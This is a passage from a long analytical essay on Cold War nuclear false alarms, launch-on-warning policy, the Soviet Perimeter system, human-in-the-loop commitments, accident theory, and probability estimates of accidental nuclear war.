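Podvig argues that the alarm could at most have led to the preliminary command. Issuing that command would still have been a serious step, partly because it gave a backup command post conditional authority to launch through a system called Perimeter.

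Two earlier false alarms had reached the General Staff, but neither led anyone to begin the launch procedure. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the General Staff received warning of a missile attack from China. The army command center cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a computer treated the path of an American missile, which the operators used for calibration, as a real attack.

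Petrov believed that anyone else on duty would have passed the warning on as real, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. But in the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed it. The officers at the others recognised it as a mistake. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody had told those officers that missiles were already on the way, but it suggests that Soviet officers were more willing to doubt a machine than Petrov thought.

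The case for greater danger rests on the timing. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack so much that the KGB ran a computer model, RYAN, meant to warn of one. Podvig replies that even in that year Petrov could judge a sudden massive attack implausible, and that Soviet planners expected a crisis to build for hours or days before a nuclear war. This is a fair account of what planners expected, but weaker evidence of how a few frightened leaders would have behaved after an officer had confirmed an attack.

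Podvig also writes that there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning, but so few documents are available that there might be none even if it had. He concedes that the command system could technically have launched missiles on warning alone, though he thinks this would have been extremely risky for the Soviet Union because its radars detected missiles so late. In his paper, he calls a catastrophe extremely unlikely, which fits the evidence better than his remark to Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". Contrary to the popular story, a launch did not depend on Petrov alone, but his report probably helped the General Staff dismiss the warning sooner.

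### Relying on one witness

Other evidence supports the outline of Petrov's story. Votintsev confirmed that the alarm happened and that a commission investigated it. The position of the sun also provides a cause for the alarm that Petrov could not have known about that night.

Petrov's testimony is the only direct evidence of his reasons. He said nothing in public for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the Soviet army, and then spent two decades telling the story to many visitors. By then he knew that he had been right and that people called him the man who saved the world. Most people's memories would have become tidier and more confident, but he kept saying that he had been unsure and had followed a feeling. This makes his account of his uncertainty more believable than his account of the exact order of his thoughts.

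Petrov did not find the fault in any of these versions. Equipment checks found nothing, and nobody at Serpukhov-15 seems to have suspected that the sun had caused the alarm. Petrov rejected the warning because it did not fit how he expected a war to look, because other people could not see the missiles, and because he knew the system was unreliable. His interviews cannot show which reason mattered most, since all three supported the same conclusion that night. They also cannot show what he would have reported if the computer had counted five hundred missiles.

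## Design and policy records: whether a machine may launch

In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had a few minutes to question the computer's warning. Planners on both sides had largely decided years earlier how much time anyone would have. They also considered arrangements that would not require anyone to order a launch.

### Firing before the warheads land

As Soviet missiles grew more accurate in the 1970s, the Pentagon expected a surprise attack to destroy many American land-based missiles in their fixed silos. Launch under attack was an inexpensive way to prevent that loss, since the American missiles would leave their silos before the Soviet warheads hit.

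A collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2019) covers the debate over launching missiles on warning of an attack, from 1958 to the early 1980s. Supporters cared mostly about deterrence. In 1970 Harold Brown, who later became Carter's defense secretary, thought the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" to Soviet planners. The ability could deter an attack even if the United States did not intend to use it, as long as Moscow could not rule out a launch. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the Air Force, recommended that the Pentagon develop the ability without announcing it, because an open policy would meet fierce opposition.

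Some senior officials opposed launch on warning. Around 1960, planners at the National Security Council thought it essential never to fire missiles on a false warning, because nobody could recall them. According to a witness, McNamara was furious when a general used launch on warning to justify buying satellites. He said the country would never do it while he was in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. But in 1968, SAC's planners called launch on warning the best military response to one kind of submarine attack, though politically unacceptable, and expected the objections to weaken as sensors improved.

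The sensors improved. A White House analyst reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false, but the new satellites might raise only one false alarm a year. The contractor McDonnell Douglas later called the chance that two different kinds of sensor would raise matching false alarms "infinitesimal". Both estimates covered only the sensors, but the worst alarms of 1979 and 1980 started in the computers that handled the sensors' reports.

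Time was the harder problem. RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Leaders who waited for radar confirmation would therefore have only about eight of the last 15 minutes to judge the warning, assemble a conference and decide. A 1981 Pentagon study examined an attack that began with submarine missiles aimed at the command system. Such an attack would leave 3.5 minutes for the whole process, and the study found no combination of equipment and procedures that was fast enough.

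A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that launch under attack might strengthen deterrence but could not replace better protection for the missiles. The president and every possible successor would have to know the warning systems well enough to decide within minutes. The study accepted that a president could decide that fast, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

The option entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before that November's false alarm. That autumn, Odom asked for it to be removed. He thought the warning system was not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also objected that the plan targeted Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that the first American explosions could destroy American warheads arriving a few minutes later. His memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. The November alarm only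 partly confirmed his worry, since the sensors had worked correctly.

### Blair's objection

Bruce Blair controlled Minuteman missiles in Montana in the early 1970s and later became the most persistent critic of launch under attack. The *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) dates the launch-on-warning posture to the late 1970s. But Blair remembered practising it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, so crews seem to have been ready for it before it was a formal option.

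Blair argued that launch under attack lowered the standard of evidence. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, earlier safeguards had called for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened, and these weakened once the option became part of war planning. The Joint Chiefs' definition supports him, since it placed the launch after warning of an attack and "prior to first impact", so leaders would have to act before any warhead had exploded. Defenders of the option could answer that satellites and radar together were confirmation enough. That is a fair answer to sensor errors, but only if leaders are willing to use 12 of the minutes available to them waiting for the radar.

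Blair's second complaint was that the process pressures the president to launch. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that insiders call this "jamming" the president. In some exercises the commander's briefing lasts as little as 30 seconds, and the president then has six minutes or less to decide. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces as the Cold War ended, said planners had built a process that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), SAC did this by assigning critical targets to land-based missiles that would survive only if they were launched early, so a president who waited could no longer carry out the plan.

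President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, NSDD 13, however, stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", while keeping Soviet planners unsure. By Blair's own account, no false alarm reached the president during the Cold War, so the pressure he describes was never tested in practice in those years.

The declassified plans required the president to give the launch order, so they do not support the claim in Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, a critique from the early 1980s, that the system would leave the decision entirely to machines. Blair more carefully called the process "quasi-automatic" and compared it to going to war by checklist, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007). A president who followed the checklist would be involved in the decision but would know almost nothing about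 the attack except what the machines had reported.

### Perimeter

Both governments also feared that a few warheads could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, or cut their communications. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with this by authorising senior officers in advance to launch under certain conditions. According to Blair, Soviet leaders would not consider that, because their political system kept control at the top. Instead, they built Perimeter to get a launch order to the missiles after the leaders were dead.

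Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from former insiders, many of whom spoke to David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand*. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes his outline, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds details. The sequence was roughly this:

1. Leaders who feared an attack would switch the system on, which gave permission in advance.
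2. Duty officers, three by Beudot's account, would take their places in a hardened concrete sphere deep underground.
3. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, flashes of light and sudden changes in air pressure.
4. The officers would find out whether they had lost all contact with the leadership.
5. If permission had come, bombs had landed and communications were dead, the officers could launch command rockets. These would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles, which could leave their silos even if their own crews were dead.

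Much of this was automatic, but a person had to act at the start and again before the rockets flew. The last step removed the most people from the launch because it bypassed missile crews across the country. Blair was uneasy that a few officers would hold the launch orders "with so much automation" around them. The United States also had command rockets, six Minuteman missiles carrying radio transmitters. Blair explains that they worked reliably only if an airborne command post first sent the launch order to underground crews, who then recorded it by voice and fired the rockets.

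Soviet designers reportedly proposed a version with no duty officers, in which computers would launch the rockets once the sensors registered an attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told an American interviewer in the early 1990s that he had worked on it and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it. Participants generally attributed the refusal to an unwillingness to let a machine start a launch that nobody could stop. These recollections date from after the Cold War, and no Soviet decision paper has been released to confirm them.

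Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system as built let leaders wait out a doubtful warning, because they could be sure that retaliation would follow. Perimeter required nuclear explosions to have occurred before a launch, so in this respect it was more cautious than the American option of launch under attack, which did not.

Perimeter was also secret. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich came to think the secrecy utterly stupid, because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. He was right about deterrence, but Perimeter could still have reassured the Soviet leaders, who knew about it.

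### RYAN

While Perimeter could respond only after bombs had fallen, the KGB's RYAN program (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") was supposed to show that an attack was becoming likely. It included a worldwide search for signs of preparation and a computer model that began operating in the late 1970s.

The fullest description of the model is in a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of American intelligence agencies. Analysts gave the model about 40,000 items on military, economic and political strength, and weighted them according to the factors Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model produced a single number for Soviet power, with American power set at 100. The KGB considered 60 safe and 40 dangerously weak. By 1984 the number had fallen to about 45.

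Soviet leaders wanted an "objective" test of whether the United States was gaining enough superiority to strike first, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*. The model was badly suited to this because its score would fall if the Soviet economy did poorly, whatever Washington intended. There was also nothing to check a score of 45 against, whereas Petrov's crew could look for missiles in the satellites' picture.

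The reports from abroad had a similar weakness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Yevgeny Primakov, the new head of foreign intelligence, ended the reporting in November 1991. It is unclear when analysts stopped running the model.

The advisory board had no Soviet archives and interviewed no Soviet officials. The World notes that the board relied mainly on a defector and on secret intelligence, and that the American analysts who had dismissed the war scare in 1984 still stood by their view. The report is good evidence that the model existed but weaker evidence of how seriously the leadership took it. The model had no known connection to any weapon.

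### Could anyone trust missile defence software?

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Some of its proposed weapons would have to hit a missile while its motor was still burning, within minutes of launch. Software would therefore have to detect the attack, pick the targets and fire, with little or no time for anyone to intervene.

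David Parnas, a software engineer, joined the program's advisory panel on computing and resigned in June 1985. In the essays that accompanied his resignation, he argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software, even if it worked. Large programs have so many possible states that testers can try only a tiny fraction. In practice, such programs become reliable through use, as people encounter faults and programmers fix them.

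SDI could not go through that process. Its designers would be guessing at the enemy's decoys and tactics, and the battle would destroy parts of the network. The only realistic test was a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct the program. Parnas added that a defence nobody trusted would not let the United States give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles in case the defence worked.

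The Eastport group, the panel he had left, answered in December 1985. It agreed that the first designs were bad, because contractors had planned the weapons and left the software until last. Those designs needed tight central coordination, and nobody could test them. The panel proposed many battle stations that would work largely on their own and exchange little data. Engineers could then test a few stations and infer how the whole system would behave. Two stations might sometimes fire at the same warhead, but the panel considered that waste acceptable.

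Parnas replied that the stations would still need one another's tracking data, partly to tell warheads from decoys, so engineers could not treat them as independent. Each station would also run a large program that had never been used in battle.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether tests of the parts can predict how the whole will behave under attack. SAGE's performance under jamming and the alarms from NORAD's message computer in June 1980 give Parnas some support. But the alarms also support the panel's preference for loosely connected parts, since SAC could check NORAD's data against its own sensor data.

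Computer scientists soon took up the argument. Parnas and the AI researcher John McCarthy were among those who debated SDI in the second issue of the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about the dangers of computers. In *Statement on Star Wars*, Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) refused SDI money for their research at Berkeley. Nobody built the full system, so the question was never settled in practice.

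### Johnson goes to court

The same issue of the digest carried "Can a Computer Declare War?" by Clifford Johnson, a Californian with a background in computing. Johnson had already sued the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in federal court over the question. A district court dismissed the suit in July 1984, and he appealed.

The transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985) records the argument before three judges. Johnson wanted a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional in peacetime. He argued that a launch on an electronic warning could start a nuclear war before Congress had declared one, and that it would hand the president's own judgment to a computer. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded that Congress could cure the first defect by approving the policy but said it could not cure the second.

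The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether the policy belonged in court at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that Congress had approved any such capability by funding it. He also said that a missile from a submarine near Washington might land in three minutes, and that under Johnson's theory the government could not prepare any response that fast. One judge thought that the ability to respond would itself be a powerful deterrent.

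The judges pressed Brisson on whether launch on warning already existed or was only under development, and her answers wavered. She had little chance of doing better, because the war plan was secret. It had included launch under attack for almost six years.

A later appeal reached the same court in 1988. This time Johnson defined launch on warning as a set of procedures that could commit missiles on a valid warning, before anyone had confirmed an explosion. The district court had dismissed the case as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Beezer (1988), in *Clifford J. Johnson v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger*, upheld the dismissal, but because Johnson had not shown the real and personal injury required to sue in federal court. The judge wrote that the danger of accidental nuclear war was speculative and shared equally by everyone, and that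 Johnson's knowledge of computers gave him no special right to complain.

The court therefore did not rule on whether a computer may make the decision to launch, or even on whether judges could consider that question. Under its reasoning, hardly anyone could bring such a case before a launch, and the courts might not survive a mistaken launch to hear one afterward.

### What governments have promised

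All five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises have since said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements up to July 2026.

| Commitment | Main wording | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Nothing enforceable; it is a joint statement to a treaty conference |
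| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Both affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No specific action, inspection or timetable |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires positive human actions | States national policy in law, without a penalty |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People take ultimate responsibility and weapons stay under human control | Nothing enforceable; China can revise it alone |
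| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Guides the executive branch, which can change it |
| Russian report to the same conference | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role | Nothing enforceable; Russia can revise it alone |

India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to accept the principle.

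The statements differ in how much they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording would allow an AI system to detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, as long as a president made the decision, even with only six minutes to do so. The American law covers the steps that follow a president's decision. The 2022 paper and the American report of 2026 go further, because "informing" a decision includes the warning that comes before it. Neither specifies what the person must do at that stage, which could mean checking sensor data or only reading a display.

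"Human in the loop" has no agreed definition. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that governments share no understanding of the phrase, or of "human control". Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Perimeter, with its few officers underground, could probably satisfy most of the wording in the table.

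In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear powers were not in active talks on how to apply or enforce the principle. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants the U.S. Congress to write a human-in-the-loop requirement into law and to build on a proposal by Elissa Slotkin for overseeing military AI.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that every nuclear power would keep its word. They cite Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that weaker states that are falling behind might be tempted to do the same. Perimeter is an imperfect precedent if its duty officers really had the final decision. It better supports their point about motive, since Soviet leaders automated as much as they did for fear that an American first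 strike would leave nobody alive to give the order.

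## Theory and calculation: how false alarms add up and when safeguards fail

Supporters of launch under attack counted on satellites and radar almost never being wrong at the same time. Since the 1980s, social scientists have argued about whether extra safeguards like these make a dangerous system safe, a question that simple arithmetic can partly answer.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the reactor's core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow recounts four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

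Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, its complexity and its tight coupling. It was complex because its parts could affect one another in ways its designers had not foreseen and its operators could not easily see. It was tightly coupled because one step followed another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure could spread before anyone understood it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system with both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will sooner or later combine to defeat the safeguards. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inescapable, even if rare. His chart of industries and organisations puts military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems, along with nuclear plants. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign any such system in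 which an accident could be catastrophic.

Perrow also described a dilemma about who should make decisions. In a tightly coupled system, people at the top need to decide quickly, because only they can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, the operators need to decide, because they are the most likely to make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Missile warning had this problem. Petrov's crew could see that the satellite's picture showed no missiles, but the people who would decide whether to respond were far above them and could not see the picture.

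The American alarms of June 1980 only partly fit the theory. A single faulty chip is what Perrow calls a component failure, which better design could have prevented. But the chip corrupted NORAD's test messages, so a safeguard had made the false warnings possible.

### High-reliability theory and Sagan's test

A Berkeley group led by the political scientist Todd La Porte observed that some hazardous organisations fail far less often than Perrow's theory suggests. The group studied American air traffic control, a California electricity company and two Navy aircraft carriers, according to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011). The researchers found that leaders treated safety as a goal equal to performance, and that staff trained constantly and studied their near misses. They also found extensive redundancy, meaning spare equipment and people able to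 catch a mistake. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that the people closest to a danger need the authority to respond to it quickly.

The Berkeley group chose these organisations because they already had excellent records. Its research shows how some safe organisations work, but it cannot show that the same habits would make another organisation safe, because organisations with bad records might have had many of them too.

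The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against formerly classified records of close calls with American nuclear weapons. The armed forces had backup systems, strict discipline and long experience, so high-reliability theory should have fitted them well. Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that these advantages did not make the arsenal safe, and that political manoeuvring and cover-ups limited what anyone learned from the incidents. Perrow credits him with improving normal accident theory by showing how the interests of rival organisations made training ineffective and often prevented learning.

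NORAD's experience partly supports both theories. The refusal to fund a separate test computer before November 1979 is the kind of failure Sagan described, but the repairs after June 1980 show that the organisation did learn, although it took three alarms.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. He denied that the theories competed and described his Berkeley group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed and suspected the group of getting too close to the organisations it studied.

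*Risky Information* (Mascini, 1998) tested one part of the argument on 208 accident and near-accident reports from a single factory. Employees judged colleagues more harshly the less closely they worked with them. This distance, together with rank and the seriousness of the event, explained about 40 per cent of the variation in harshness. Mascini counts the result in Perrow's favour, because learning from accidents depends on honest reports. But evidence that reports are biased does not show that accidents are unavoidable.

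Engineers have criticised both sides. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley cases were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The good records of these organisations therefore do not contradict Perrow. But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can often simplify a system and remove the hazard. This is a little unfair, since Perrow himself recommended simpler and looser designs. Still, NORAD's redesigned test messages, which had no space for a missile count, illustrate their point well.

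Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the main arguments have hardly changed and notes complaints that nobody has defined the central terms precisely. The record of missile warning is unlikely to settle the dispute. High-reliability theory would predict a long period without an accidental war, but such a period is also compatible with an accident being inevitable but rare, and neither theory predicts how rare.

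### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the chance of a missile attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of peaceful days, or nearly four times a year. American officers held threat assessment conferences at about that rate in early 1980. The chance of attack and the detection rate are invented for the example.

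Over 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, because nearly all of those days would be peaceful, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. The chance that an alarm is real equals the probability of a real alarm divided by the probability of any alarm:

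(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

After the alarm, an attack is about a hundred times more likely than it was that morning, but still very unlikely. Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely was therefore a sound reason to doubt the alarm, even though it gave him no information about the satellites.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it sounded. In a severe crisis, an officer might put that likelihood at 1 in 100 for the day. The same alarm from the same sensor would then be right half the time. Nobody can measure this starting probability, because no such attack has ever happened. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, treats it as a degree of belief and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

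### A second sensor and a shared fault

Adding a radar that is as accurate as the satellite and makes its mistakes independently would cut false alarms from 1 day in 100 to 1 in 10,000, if officers responded only when both sensors gave an alarm on the same day. Checking the timing would cut them further. Radar should detect real missiles about 12 minutes after the satellite does, so officers could ignore any radar alarm that does not come within 15 minutes of the satellite's. Two unrelated mistakes would rarely happen that close together.

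The last row of the table adds a computer that handles reports from both sensors. On one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, the computer produces a false warning that appears to come from both.

| Warning rule | Attacks reported in 10 million days | False alarms in 10 million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors on the same day | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
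| Two sensors within 15 minutes | 98 | 10 | 90% |
| Two sensors within 15 minutes, with a faulty shared computer | 98 | 10,010 | 1% |

The second sensor makes the warning believable, but the shared computer removes nearly all of that gain. This is a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards assumed to be independent. A third sensor connected to the same computer would prevent most of the ten coincidences but none of the 10,000 computer faults. An alarm would be more likely real than false only if such faults were rarer than real attacks, which here means less than one in 274 years. No test could establish that in advance. Giving officers a way to bypass the computer, such as the direct sensor data that SAC received in 1980, is more practical.

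Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, reached a similar conclusion in 1987. According to the notes on his work in *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same time, but if they can fail in the same way, the "system may defeat itself".

A crisis can also make the evidence less independent. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. An officer is right to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but intelligence cannot replace a second sensor. Radar confirms a launch at a particular moment, whereas tension can last for weeks and would seem to confirm every false alarm in that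 time.

Blair also reported that NORAD was prepared in a crisis to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. The precaution made some sense, but it meant that NORAD could take a broken radar as further evidence for a satellite's false alarm.

### Moving the threshold

A simple example quantifies the trade-off between false alarms and missed launches. Suppose an infrared sensor gives every heat source a score. Harmless sources score 0 on average and missiles score 3. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless sources score higher than some missiles.

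| Score that triggers an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 harmless sources | Missed launches per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 23 | 159 |
| 3 | 1 | 500 |

No alarm setting eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms. Combining sensors involves the same trade-off. If two sensors each independently miss 1 per cent of attacks, a rule that requires both to give an alarm will miss about 2 per cent, while a rule that accepts either one will miss only 1 in 10,000 but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as a single sensor.

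The best setting depends on what officers will do with the warning. If losing the bombers on the ground would be a thousand times worse than alerting them needlessly, SAC should start their engines whenever the chance of attack is above about 1 in 1,000. An alarm from the single sensor in the earlier example brings the chance close to that level. SAC's old rule of alerting the force on any indication of attack followed this reasoning, which leaves out the risk of alarming the Soviet Union.

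Launching missiles requires much better evidence than starting engines, so the two decisions need different thresholds. If a mistaken launch would be at least as bad as failing to launch under a real attack, the chance of attack would have to be above one half to justify launching. The threshold should probably be much higher, since a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, whereas a country that waited would still have its submarines.

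### Estimates of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues tried to use this reasoning to estimate the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the events that could cause it. The analyst adds the rates of events that could each be enough on their own, and multiplies by the probability of each condition that must also hold. Two serious false alarms a year, each with a 3 per cent chance of reaching the president and a one in three chance of then leading to a launch, would give about 0.02 launches a year.

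Their tree has three starting points:

- Two kinds of sensor give a false alarm together.
- During a crisis, officers cannot explain an alarm from one sensor before time runs out.
- Leaders mistake a nuclear explosion set off by terrorists for an attack by the other country.

A computer drew values for the inputs 10,000 times from ranges like these:

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
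| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | Any value, averaging one in three | One case, in 1995 |
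| The same chance in a crisis | Any value, averaging one in two | No cases |

The median result was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range of 0.001 to 5 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries would require two kinds of sensor in calm times but might accept one in a crisis. They treated the time needed to explain an alarm as random, with long delays much rarer than short ones. If the average is 3.5 minutes, American officers with 20 minutes to decide would fail to explain about 0.3 per cent of alarms in time. With just over three minutes, which the model allows for a missile from a nearby submarine, they would fail to explain about 40 per cent. Because of this difference, moving both countries' submarines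 away from each other's coasts cut the median annual risk in the model from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time cut it to 0.5 per cent.

The weakest inputs concern what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider a nuclear response, in 1995, when Russian warning crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues derived the average of one in three for calm times from that single case. The average of one in two for a crisis reflects complete ignorance. They acknowledge this weakness and advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

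Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of an alarm reaching the president from the number of earlier alarms that had not. Fewer past alarms therefore provided less evidence that the next one would not reach the president either, so reducing false alarms lowered the estimated risk by less than it should have. They also assumed that Russian warning systems worked much like American ones, and they had no American counts after the mid-1980s, when NORAD stopped publishing them.

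Another researcher, Martin Hellman, had estimated the risk of nuclear war between the two countries at about 1 per cent a year, which is close to the median in the 2013 model. The agreement is weaker than it looks because Hellman's estimate covers every route to war, not only false alarms. The two estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

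### What a record without a war can show

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, during which no false alarm had led to war. By a standard statistical test, that record is evidence against an annual risk above 8 per cent, but only weak evidence against lower risks. The chance of 37 years without such a war is about 47 per cent if the annual risk is 2 per cent, and about 72 per cent if it is 0.9 per cent.

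The record of overrides is even shorter. If officers had rejected ten out of ten comparable alarms, the same test would still allow a failure rate of up to 26 per cent per alarm.

Survivorship bias also makes it hard to judge how reliable overrides are. Historians can study the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 because none of them led to a nuclear war. If one had, there might be no inquiry or declassified memorandum, and perhaps nobody to read them. If records could survive only when every final override succeeded, they would look the same whether overrides nearly always work or the world has been lucky. But a nuclear war might well leave survivors and some records, so the absence of a war is some evidence that overrides work, though weaker evidence than 37 safe years would be at an ordinary factory.

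Perrow reports that after a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases from chemical plants in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were not, because the wind, the time of day or the distance from houses happened to be favourable. Investigators could compare those releases with Bhopal and see which conditions had made the difference. They cannot do the same for Petrov's alarm, because no nuclear war has started by mistake.

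Failures at the lower levels remain visible despite survivorship bias. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft because of false data, and the 1978 Soviet warning of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff. Researchers can use such cases to estimate how often a false alarm passes the first checks, but they have almost no data on the last check, a leader's decision.

The record also does not show whether officers could tell a false alarm from a real attack. No real attack ever came, so an officer who had rejected every warning without looking at it would have been right every time.

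## Controlled experiments: how people and AI models respond to warnings and crises

In an experiment, researchers can mix true and false warnings and count how often people tell them apart, which nobody can do with the Cold War alarms. Psychologists working with NASA ran such tests in the 1990s, as computers took over more work in airliner cockpits. They were studying automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it doesn't report even when other evidence shows them.

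### Following the computer

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

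The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions. The averages below come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment.

| | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Followed, of six wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
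| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

An accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted every wrong instruction, yet 23 per cent of the students followed all six, and only one student followed none. Over the whole session, the aid improved performance. People performed better without it only when it failed, a qualification missing from the abstract of the 1999 paper.

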